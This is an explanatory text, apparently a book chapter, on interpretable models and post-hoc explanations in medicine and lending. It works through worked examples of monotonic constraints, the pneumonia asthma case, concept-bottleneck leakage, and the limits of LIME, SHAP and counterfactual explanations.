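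Even with tabular data, a small gain in performance may be too valuable to give up. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable methods in medicine, illustrates this objection with an invented case. One model predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care from five measurements that doctors understand, and detects 75% of arrests. Another uses hundreds of variables in combinations that are hard to interpret, and detects 85%. For every 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the second model would alert staff to 100 more.

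*Stop comparing spells* first replies that such gaps often arise because developers have put too little work into the interpretable model. That is a reason to work harder on it, but it does not help if the gap remains. The hospital should also compare the models' false alarms. If the second model raised them from 5% to 10% of the patients who are not in danger, it would produce 4,950 more among 99,000 such patients, and staff might begin to ignore the alarms. If it detects more arrests without this drawback, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths.

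*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that intrinsically explainable models cannot handle many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. This is persuasive where the patient and the hospital both want the most accurate prediction, since the patient gains directly from it. It is less persuasive for a benefits office or a lender, whose interests can conflict with those of the person it decides about. An applicant who has been wrongly refused gains nothing from the model's higher average accuracy and needs reasons she can dispute.

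## Putting domain knowledge into the model

An applicant can dispute the reasons for a refusal only if they mean something in the field, and practitioners usually know which reasons do. Their domain knowledge does not enter a trained model by itself, because training only adjusts the parameters until the errors stop falling. Developers have to put it there, and they can do so at several points. For a lender, these might be:

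| Where it enters | What practitioners contribute | What becomes easier to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether a "bad loan" means a late payment or a default | What the score predicts |
| Features | Inputs they can name, such as missed payments | Which facts the decision depended on |
| Direction constraints | More missed payments may not lower the risk | Which way a change in one fact can move the score |
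| Additive curves | Corrections to parts of a curve that make no sense | How much each fact added to the score |
| Intermediate concepts | Named judgements, such as "unstable income" | Which judgement led to the result |
| Rules | Policies that a network must respect, or a check on rules drawn out of it | What the network may not do, or roughly what it does |

### Targets, features and direction

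The target is the outcome that the model learns to predict. A lender might count a past loan as bad if the borrower was ever 30 days late, or only if she stopped paying altogether. A borrower who always pays, but 30 days late, is bad only under the first definition. An applicant who is told she is "high risk" needs to know which definition the lender used, and she can't learn that from an explanation of how the model calculates its score. If the model's features have plain names, she can also check whether the lender had the right figure for each.

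A direction constraint forbids the model to respond to a feature in a way that practitioners know to be wrong. In this invented example, the records contradict what any credit officer would expect:

| Missed payments | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 7 | 14% |

In a lender's data, 20 of the 100 borrowers with two missed payments defaulted, compared with 7 of the 50 with three. Borrowers with three missed payments therefore look safer, but three more defaults among them would have removed the difference. Isotonic regression fits the data as closely as possible without letting the estimated risk fall as missed payments increase. Here it merges the two groups, which gives 27 defaults among 150 borrowers, and assigns both a risk of 18%. The lender's staff can then promise applicants that missing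 another payment never improves the score if everything else is equal.

### Why asthma looked protective

Practitioners can correct a pattern only if they can see it. In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

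The project also tried a method that learns readable rules from data. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

An invented example shows why the rule was dangerous. If 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but intensive care reduces this to 5%, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die, then a model fitted to the hospital's records ranks asthmatics among the safest patients, because the records contain only the 5%. A hospital that followed the model would send them home, where their risk is 20%. The model predicts the risk of death with the care past patients received, but the hospital needs to know the risk without it.

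The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of several possible repairs, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment, and a network could then have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find its weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or a positive number.

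Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model, in which each feature has its own curve, and added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They tried the same methods on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

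| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

About 11% of the pneumonia patients died, so the test group contained roughly 470 deaths, and differences of a few thousandths between the models' scores could be due to chance. The results support the claim that the additive model was as accurate as the opaque models, but they are weaker evidence that it was more accurate. On this data set, the neural network of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, and the additive model achieved most of that improvement.

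The curves show a doctor how much each finding contributes. The model adds up points and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)). A patient with a typical risk of 10% has a total of −2.2. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which raises the total to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and the doctors could remove or redraw the effect. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more intensive care, and recommend investigating before editing those terms. In the abstract of his AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart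 disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the readable rules did not include them. If that is right, correcting the network only for asthma would have left other patients in danger.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* reports no accuracy for the repaired model, and a test on the same records would be a poor guide because the asthmatic patients in the test group had also received intensive care. A model that rates them as low-risk therefore scores better than one that does not. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the model's correctness depends on its use. The unrepaired version suits a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under the usual care, but doctors must not use it to decide on treatment.

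Reading the curves has limits. The pneumonia model's risk jumps at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, or an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show only correlations, and that removing a feature and retraining the model can change the remaining curves. Deleting asthma before training might therefore shift part of its effect to a related feature, such as wheezing. The readmission model also has 4,456 terms, far more than doctors can inspect one by one. They can look at the terms that matter most for a given patient, but an error like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the rest.

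Expert knowledge can also reduce accuracy when it replaces detail in the data. For the original project, medical experts had divided measurements into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Editing a curve by hand

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a program that lets experts redraw the curves of an additive model on screen. They worked with a physician to repair the pneumonia model by removing the asthma effect, so that the model assigned asthmatic patients an average risk. Their true risk without intensive care may well be higher, but the records do not show by how much.

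The age curve had another fault. After 100, the predicted risk dropped to that of patients 30 years younger, probably because the data contained so few people of that age. The team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients from the training data, this reduced accuracy by 0.0004. But the edit affected only 28 of those patients, and for two of them (7%) a correct prediction of survival became a wrong prediction of death. Anyone judging an edit should therefore count errors among the people it affects, preferably on records that the developers did not use for training, because the effect on new patients could differ. The program also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women.

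Another physician edited a model that predicts whether a child in hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104 °F (39.4 to 40 °C). The physician flattened the dip, fearing that a child could die because her temperature happened to fall within it. The physician kept another irregularity, a plateau in risk over a range of moderately fast breathing rates, because asthma and bronchiolitis often cause such breathing and seldom call for sepsis treatment.

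Experts can agree that a pattern in a model makes sense and still disagree about whether to correct it. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse than those with a little. Five said this made sense, since people without debts often have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because other features already covered inexperience and the other because they did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third left the pattern in place, and a fourth would not raise the scores without asking finance experts.

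Two participants said they had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants. The explanation remains true after such an edit because the lender calculates the score from the edited curve. But editing gives the people who do it a lot of power, and one participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer records every edit, with room for the reason, so that an auditor can read it later. A lender can also ask two experts to edit the same curve independently. If their versions differ, the lender should find out whether they disagree about borrowers, which only new data can settle, or about policy, which needs a decision from someone with authority.

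### A sensible curve for the wrong target

Editing a model can hide a fault in what it was trained to predict. The sepsis model was trained to predict whether a child had been treated for sepsis, which is not the same as having sepsis. The temperature curve may have dipped because doctors first waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and so began treatment too late for it to be counted in the data. Removing the dip makes the curve look as a doctor would expect, but the model still predicts treatment rather than sepsis.

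Suppose two groups of 1,000 children each have 50 cases of sepsis. Doctors recognise and treat 45 cases in the first group and 30 in the second, and treat nobody else. A model that uses treatment as the label for sepsis will learn average risks of 4.5% and 3%, although the true risk is 5% in both groups. The developers can add the constraint that a higher fever may not lower the predicted risk, but the model can satisfy it in both groups and still underestimate the risk far more in the second. A health system that uses the cost of care as a proxy for need can have the same problem.

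Finding this error requires a better measure of the outcome, because the error does not appear in any chart of the curves. Someone has to obtain that measure for at least a sample of cases, for instance by having specialists review the full medical records, and then compare it with the predicted risk in each group.

Constraints can remove the evidence that would have led people to a fault. If the developers of the pneumonia models had required from the start that asthma not lower the predicted risk, the models would have treated asthma as neutral. Nobody would have seen the strange pattern or asked about intensive care, and the same error about chest pain could have stayed in the model. Developers should first train a version without constraints, then check where the constraints change it. A small dip in defaults among 50 borrowers is probably noise. If 5,000 borrowers with three missed payments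 defaulted less often than those with two, the lender should find out why before smoothing the curve.

### Named concepts between the data and the result

A concept bottleneck model can be used on data that lacks features an expert can name, such as X-rays and bank statements. It first predicts a list of features that practitioners have chosen and named, then computes its result from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applies this design to knee X-rays. The model grades ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowing of the joint space, then uses the grades to rate the severity of osteoarthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has wrongly reported bone spurs can correct that grade, and the model recalculates the rating.

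This only works if the number for each concept means what its name suggests. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain why it may not. Developers often train both stages together, looking for the lowest value of:

λ × errors in the concepts + errors in the result

Nothing in this sum prevents the concept stage from using the number for one concept to pass on other information that helps the result stage. Researchers call this leakage. In an invented example, borrowers default if their income is unstable or their debts are heavy, and the four possible combinations are equally common. The model reads their bank statements and gives these numbers for "unstable income":

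| Income | Debts | Number for "unstable income" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Light | 0.1 | Repays |
| Stable | Heavy | 0.4 | Defaults |
| Unstable | Light | 0.9 | Defaults |
| Unstable | Heavy | 0.9 | Defaults |

If any score above 0.5 counts as "unstable", the model gets the concept right every time. The result stage is also right every time if it refuses everyone who scores above 0.25. But the score of 0.4 contains information about debts, even though it is labelled as a score for income. An applicant with a stable income and heavy debts would learn that the model had correctly judged her income to be stable and had refused her anyway.

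Developers can test for leakage by replacing the predicted concepts with their true values. Here the 0.4 becomes 0, the result stage wrongly approves the borrower, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A result stage trained on the true values of both concepts would have stayed at 100%, so leakage accounts for the whole loss. Parisini and colleagues ran this test on two models trained on the same artificial data. Before the test, the models were about equally accurate, at 99.3% and 99.5% for the concepts and 99.0% and 99.1% for the result. With true concepts, one model lost nothing to leakage and the other lost 30 percentage points.

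A large loss in this test proves leakage, but a model can pass and still leak. Parisini and colleagues therefore also calculate what share of the uncertainty about the result disappears when one knows the predicted concept, and subtract the share that disappears when one knows its true value. In the example, the true state of a borrower's income removes 38% of the uncertainty about default and the leaky number removes all of it, so the score is 0.62. A concept without this kind of leakage scores zero. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a similar check, which starts with the concepts least related to the result. If their predicted values forecast the result better than their true values do, the predictions contain information beyond the concepts they are supposed to represent.

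A low leakage score does not always mean that a model's concepts explain its result. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model and only 0.0017 for another design, but the second design scored so well because it predicts the result from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes similar bypasses in several designs. Developers should therefore change some concepts and check whether the result changes at all before they measure leakage. The measures are also new. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested theirs mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to compute it.

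*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before the result stage uses it. With rounding, a model in the example that has only the income concept would be right 75% of the time, and it would need "heavy debts" as a second concept to return to 100%. Developers can also increase λ, the weight on concept errors. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that with λ above about 10 the models often predicted the result less accurately or leaked more again.

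Leakage can also be a sign that the experts' list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. In training, the model may then learn to include signs of spread in its score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks.

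### Rules put into a network or drawn out of it

Practitioners can also state their knowledge as rules. Ciatto and colleagues call knowledge symbolic if it is written in a language that both people and computers can interpret, such as if-then rules. They count 117 methods for injecting symbolic knowledge into trained models, which gives developers more control. They count another 132 for extracting it, which lets developers inspect what a model has learned.

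A simple way to inject a rule is to penalise violations during training:

total to minimise = prediction errors + μ × rule violations

A lender's policy might forbid loans to anyone in bankruptcy proceedings. If the network gives such an applicant a 0.3 probability of approval, the total rises by 0.3 × μ, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This makes violations rarer, but they can still occur with new applicants. The developers can estimate how many remain by running the network on many made-up bankrupt applicants. If the policy allows no exceptions, it is safer to enforce it with an ordinary written rule before applications reach the network. Staff can then fully explain refusals under that rule, but the rule doesn't explain the network's decisions about other applicants.

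Developers can extract rules by running many cases through the network and fitting a small decision tree to its outputs. They then measure fidelity, the share of new cases in which the tree and the network agree. At a fidelity of 95%, the tree disagrees with the network about one applicant in 20, so it cannot explain the network's decision about that applicant. Experts can still use the tree to look for suspicious patterns like the asthma rule. If the lender wants to make decisions with a readable model, it should normally fit that model directly to the outcomes, as Zhang's coupon experiment suggested.

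### How three projects shared knowledge

Before anyone can name a concept or correct a curve, practitioners and developers have to understand each other. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied how this happened in three projects. An Australian tax agency wanted to predict who would fall behind with land tax, and a state health department wanted to detect sepsis among patients in emergency waiting rooms. The third project, at an American conglomerate, checked the safety documents of about 80,000 new contractors a year. The researchers held 15 interviews with 11 people and described six gaps that such projects have to close:

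| Gap between | Problem |
|---|---|
| Data scientists and domain experts | They think about the task in different ways |
| Data scientists and the field | They know too little about it to build a relevant model |
| Domain experts and the model | They lack the technical skills to interpret it |
| Data scientists and the model | They may not fully understand an opaque model either |
| Domain experts and the field | Their own view of it is biased or incomplete |
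| The model and the field | It does not represent the field accurately |

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues identify three mechanisms that narrowed these gaps: developing a shared understanding, discovering new domain knowledge, and changing how people work. Early on, most progress came from people explaining things to each other. The leader of the tax collection team took the data scientists through every step from the first notice to legal action. The data scientists explained to tax staff why a 90% probability of debt did not justify sending letters automatically. A business architect in the tax project and a clinical director in the sepsis project translated between the two sides. The systems' own explanations became more important once staff began using the systems. For example, a nurse could click on a patient on the sepsis screen to see which factors had raised the predicted risk.

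Building the models also changed what the experts believed. Nurses had treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis and a pulse of 119 as harmless. Work on the model showed that such cut-offs were poor predictors, and the hospital reconsidered its criteria. The team also discovered that nurses were too busy to make the waiting-room rounds in the official procedure. At the tax agency, the data showed that some debtors wrongly believed that their payment plans from earlier years were still running. Other debtors, mostly under 35, had moved without updating their address. The agency began to contact this age group by email, and more of them paid on time.

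One of the tax project's explanations deserves more caution because it describes only one of the model's two components. The team combined the outputs of a neural network and a random forest, then showed staff which features mattered most to the random forest. If the network rated a taxpayer as risky and the random forest did not, the features shown would not explain the warning. The developers could check how often the components disagree and mark those cases.

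The study is small, and most of the people interviewed had built or managed the systems, so they had reason to see them as successes. The sepsis model had only been piloted. The researchers did not interview any taxpayers, patients or contractors, so their findings concern understanding inside the organisation. They also note that the findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how their system is built, and that many now buy finished products. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a thesis based partly on a study of scientists and software developers, likewise argues that explanations for experts should be developed through continuing collaboration. The thesis is also about experts, so it does not address how the people affected by decisions understand them.

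### When experts dispute the right answer

In the contractor project, the compliance manager who had written the assessment criteria compared her judgements with those of an early prototype in a blind test. When they differed, a data scientist pointed to the relevant passage in the document, and she had to admit that some of the errors were her own. In many fields, no such document exists to settle disagreements, and the ground truth (the labels developers treat as correct) is itself an expert opinion. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lebovitz and colleagues, which found that the ground truth used to train a model may not be true. Without reliable labels, an organisation cannot judge how well a model performs and may abandon it.

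Developers can detect the problem by having two or more experts label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Say two doctors each find sepsis in 20 of 100 patient files and agree on 80 of the files. That sounds high, but if they had picked their 20 cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

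(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model that matches one of these doctors in 90% of the files might match the other in as few as 70%. The hospital could truthfully advertise either figure as the model's accuracy, so it should also tell patients whose judgement the figure refers to. Developers should use laboratory results or the later course of the illness to settle disputed cases where possible. Where it isn't, they should report the disagreement rather than present one doctor's labels as fact.

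Feedback from users can make disputed labels look more reliable than they are. Reviewers in the contractor project see the model's assessment, can override it, and leave comments that the data scientists use to retrain it. This corrects some errors, but reviewers who see the model's assessment first may come to accept it in doubtful cases. The retrained model's assessments will then match theirs more often, even if neither the reviewers nor the model have become more accurate. To check for this, the company can regularly give reviewers a sample of documents without the model's assessment and compare their answers with those they give when they can see it.

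## Drawing explanations from an opaque model and checking them

Some deployers keep an opaque model because it is clearly more accurate than any readable one, or because they bought it and cannot change it. They can still produce post-hoc explanations, commonly with LIME, Shapley attribution or counterfactual search. Each method runs the model on altered versions of a case and compares the outputs, so nobody needs to understand the model's parameters.

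Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 0.45. One applicant has existing debt and a short job history, and the model puts her risk at 0.80. The developers keep her other details fixed and run the model on all four combinations of these two factors:

| | Long job history | Short job history |
|---|---|---|
| No debt | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Existing debt | 0.50 | 0.80 |

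Debt raises the risk by 0.30 for someone with a long job history and by 0.50 for someone with a short one. The difference of 0.20 is the interaction between the two factors. The lender could send the applicant this table, which shows the full effect of both factors on her result. With many more factors, the table would be too long to read, so an explanation method has to summarise it and leave something out.

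### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a readable model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of a picture.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts switched off.
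3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to these outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

In the loan example, only four versions of the application are possible. Suppose the developers give the real application a weight of 1, the two versions with one change 0.1, and the version with both changes 0.01. The best fit is then:

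risk ≈ 0.035 + 0.482 × debt + 0.282 × short job history

For the applicant, this gives 0.80, which is correct. Without the debt, it gives 0.32, close to the model's 0.30. For someone with neither factor, it gives 0.035, far below the model's 0.20, but LIME is designed to be accurate only near the case being explained.

The applicant learns from this that both factors counted against her and that debt counted more, but not whether changing either would be enough. The numbers also depend on the weights the developers chose. If all four versions count equally, the best fit gives debt 0.40 and job history 0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a weighted sum may fit badly even close to the case if the model's output changes direction sharply there. Developers can measure the misfit on the altered copies and should report it with the explanation.

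### Shapley attribution: an average over all orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to trained models under the name SHAP. The method starts from a base value, here the risk of 0.20 for someone with neither factor. It adds the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order:

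| Order | Debt adds | Short job history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Job history first | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The shares always add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and the base value, which is 0.60 in this example. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine this property with two others. The first is that a missing feature gets no share. The second is that a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features.

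Ten features can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of orders or use shortcuts for particular types of model. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so to leave a feature out, programs commonly fill the gap with values from other people and average the results. This often assumes that features are independent, so the program may run the model on impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

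The applicant can read from her shares that debt accounts for two thirds of the difference between her risk and the base value. But the average has split the interaction of 0.20 equally between the two factors, and she cannot tell that it exists. This matters when she wants to know what to do, because other models would give her exactly the same shares:

| Model | Neither | Debt only | Short job history only | Both | Single change that gets her the loan |
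|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the lender's) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Clearing the debt |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Either |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | None |

In all three, debt gets a share of 0.40 and job history 0.20. An adviser who saw only the shares could not tell her whether to clear the debt, wait a year, or do both.

### Counterfactual search: the nearest case with a different result

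A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, tells an applicant that the lender refused her at an income of £30,000 and would have lent to her at £45,000. To find such statements, a program keeps the model fixed and varies the case, looking for the version x′ with the lowest value of:

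λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance between x and x′

Here x is the real case. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the desired one. To compare changes in different units, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. If debts typically vary by 4,000 euros and job histories by two years, clearing a debt of 8,000 euros counts as 2, and three more years in the job count as 1.5. This distance measure favours changing only a few features, which keeps the statement short.

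A longer job history alone leaves the loan applicant's risk at 0.50, so the lender would still refuse her. Clearing her debt alone lowers it to 0.30, and making both changes lowers it to 0.20. Clearing the debt is therefore the nearest change that would get her the loan.

She now has a goal, and she can check whether the lender has recorded a debt that she already repaid. Wachter and colleagues consider this kind of check an important use of counterfactuals. But the statement does not justify the model's treatment of debt or mention her job history, which accounts for 0.30 of her risk as long as she has the debt. It also holds only for the present model and threshold, so she could clear the debt and then face a stricter model next year.

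### Checking faithfulness to the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to a reader. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) attributes this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg and notes that convincing explanations can misrepresent a model. Faithfulness is therefore the first thing to check, and checking it takes more than reading the explanation.

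The clearest test uses models for which we already know which features matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any case, and LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that the method can work, but these models were simple enough to understand without it.

Developers can test an explanation of an opaque model by removing the features it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes more than when they remove random features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) applied this test to models that predict how goods travel. Removing the top five features according to SHAP reversed 22.5% of predictions, compared with 17.8% for LIME and 5.2% for random features. Both methods had therefore found features that these models use.

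Identifying which features matter to a model is easier than getting their effects right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal components of a language model, then altered the components directly to measure their effects. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated modestly with the sizes of the real effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28, but the correlation for the direction of the effects was indistinguishable from zero. An applicant who is told that a feature counted against her relies on the direction being correct.

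Results also vary between data sets. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME both had a violation rate of 6% in a faithfulness test on Californian house prices. On wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. A lender therefore can't rely on a test that used other data.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that accepted measures may rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the loan example, suppose explanation P gives debt 0.90 and job history 0.80, while explanation Q gives them 0.40 and 0.45. Removing debt lowers the risk by 0.50, and removing job history lowers it by 0.30. P ranks higher in a test that removes each explanation's top feature, because debt has the larger effect. Q ranks higher if the test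 is how closely the numbers match the two real changes, with errors of 0.10 and 0.15 against P's 0.40 and 0.50. P is more useful for finding the main factor and Q for estimating the size of its effect, so the developers should choose the measure according to what the applicant will do with the explanation.

### Stability under small changes

Developers can check whether an explanation is stable by rerunning the method on the same case with different random samples, then on cases that differ slightly, for instance by ten euros of income. If the model's output hardly changes but the main reason does, that reason should not be presented to the applicant as fact.

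LIME can have this fault because it draws its altered copies at random. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques*, explain that the problem grows with the number of inputs. A picture has three colour values for every pixel, and fitting even a weighted sum to so many inputs takes very many copies. With too few, the results become unstable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP in a method for detecting unequal treatment and found SHAP more stable.

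Someone can also exploit instability. Berkouk and colleagues describe an experiment by Dombrowski and others, who altered pictures in ways the eye cannot detect. The network's prediction stayed the same, but the explanation highlighted whatever pixels the researchers wanted. This is a serious weakness when the organisation that produces the explanation also has an interest in how the decision looks.

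Developers cannot tell whether an explanation is correct from its stability alone. If the output of the lender's model really jumps at an income of 2,000 euros, the explanations for applicants at 1,995 and 2,005 euros should differ. Developers should therefore check the model's outputs for similar cases before they blame the explanation method.

### Agreement between methods

If several explanation methods give different reasons for one decision, the deployer has to choose among them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, 21 of whom had often seen them disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan decision, where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first and against it in the second.

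The team then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes. On the COMPAS data, which has seven features per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked a neural network's features in partly reversed order. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words.

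Agreement between explanation methods can look better than it is when there are few features. One measure is the share of the top five features that two methods have in common. With only seven features, any two lists of five share at least three, so the lowest possible score is 60%.

Krishna and colleagues also showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A deployer could therefore choose the explanation that suits it best. It can avoid this by committing to a method and its settings before seeing any results.

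Two methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. In the loan example, LIME gives debt 0.48 and Shapley attribution gives it 0.40. LIME with these weights mostly measures what debt adds for someone with a short job history, which is 0.50. Shapley attribution gives equal weight to this and to the 0.30 that debt adds for someone with a long job history. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. A lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but would still need the removal test, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

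### Dependence on the baseline

A Shapley share measures a difference from some starting point, and the developers choose that point. The applicant's shares change with it:

| She is compared with | Base value | Share of debt | Share of job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither factor | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The average of the four combinations, equally common | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
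| Someone with debt and a long job history | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last comparison could arise if the lender used its existing borrowers as background data and they all had debts and steady jobs. Debt then gets a share of zero because it does not distinguish the applicant from them, even though clearing the debt is the only single change that would get her the loan. A lender that sends out such shares should always name the comparison group, and an applicant should not take a share of zero to mean that the feature made no difference.

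### Whether the person can make the change

A counterfactual can be correct but useless. Wachter and colleagues tested their search for counterfactuals on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a simple measure of distance, the search produced counterfactuals that raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's to −1.6. It also gave race, which was recorded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

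The researchers divided each change by the feature's typical variation, which brought the grades back into the normal range, and forced race to be 0 or 1. For black students, the search then proposed a higher exam score and a change of race to white. Students can't change their race, but the result shows that the prediction depended on it. A counterfactual that omits race doesn't show that the prediction ignored race, since a search reports only some of the features that matter. In the same experiment, none of the counterfactuals for white students mentioned race.

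A counterfactual is useful as advice only if it excludes changes the person cannot make, such as becoming younger. It should also include the side effects of the change. If the loan applicant clears her debt with her savings, and the model also uses savings, her risk might fall to 0.48 instead of 0.30, and the lender would refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such side effects because accurate causal models are hard to build and unnecessary for finding errors in a person's data, though they are needed for planning. A lender can account for the most common side effects by running the model on realistic combinations of changes and offering several options.

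### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a deeper consequence of the dependence on a baseline. The result covers every attribution method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if a model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's share must depend only on its own effect. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

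Suppose a lender predicts default from income alone. An applicant's risk is 0.50 and the average is 0.30. Income is the only feature, so its share must be the whole difference, 0.20. That share is the same whether her risk would fall, rise or stay level if her income increased slightly, because all three risk curves can pass through 0.50 at her income and have the same average, provided they differ elsewhere. She therefore can't use the share to find out whether earning a little more would help.

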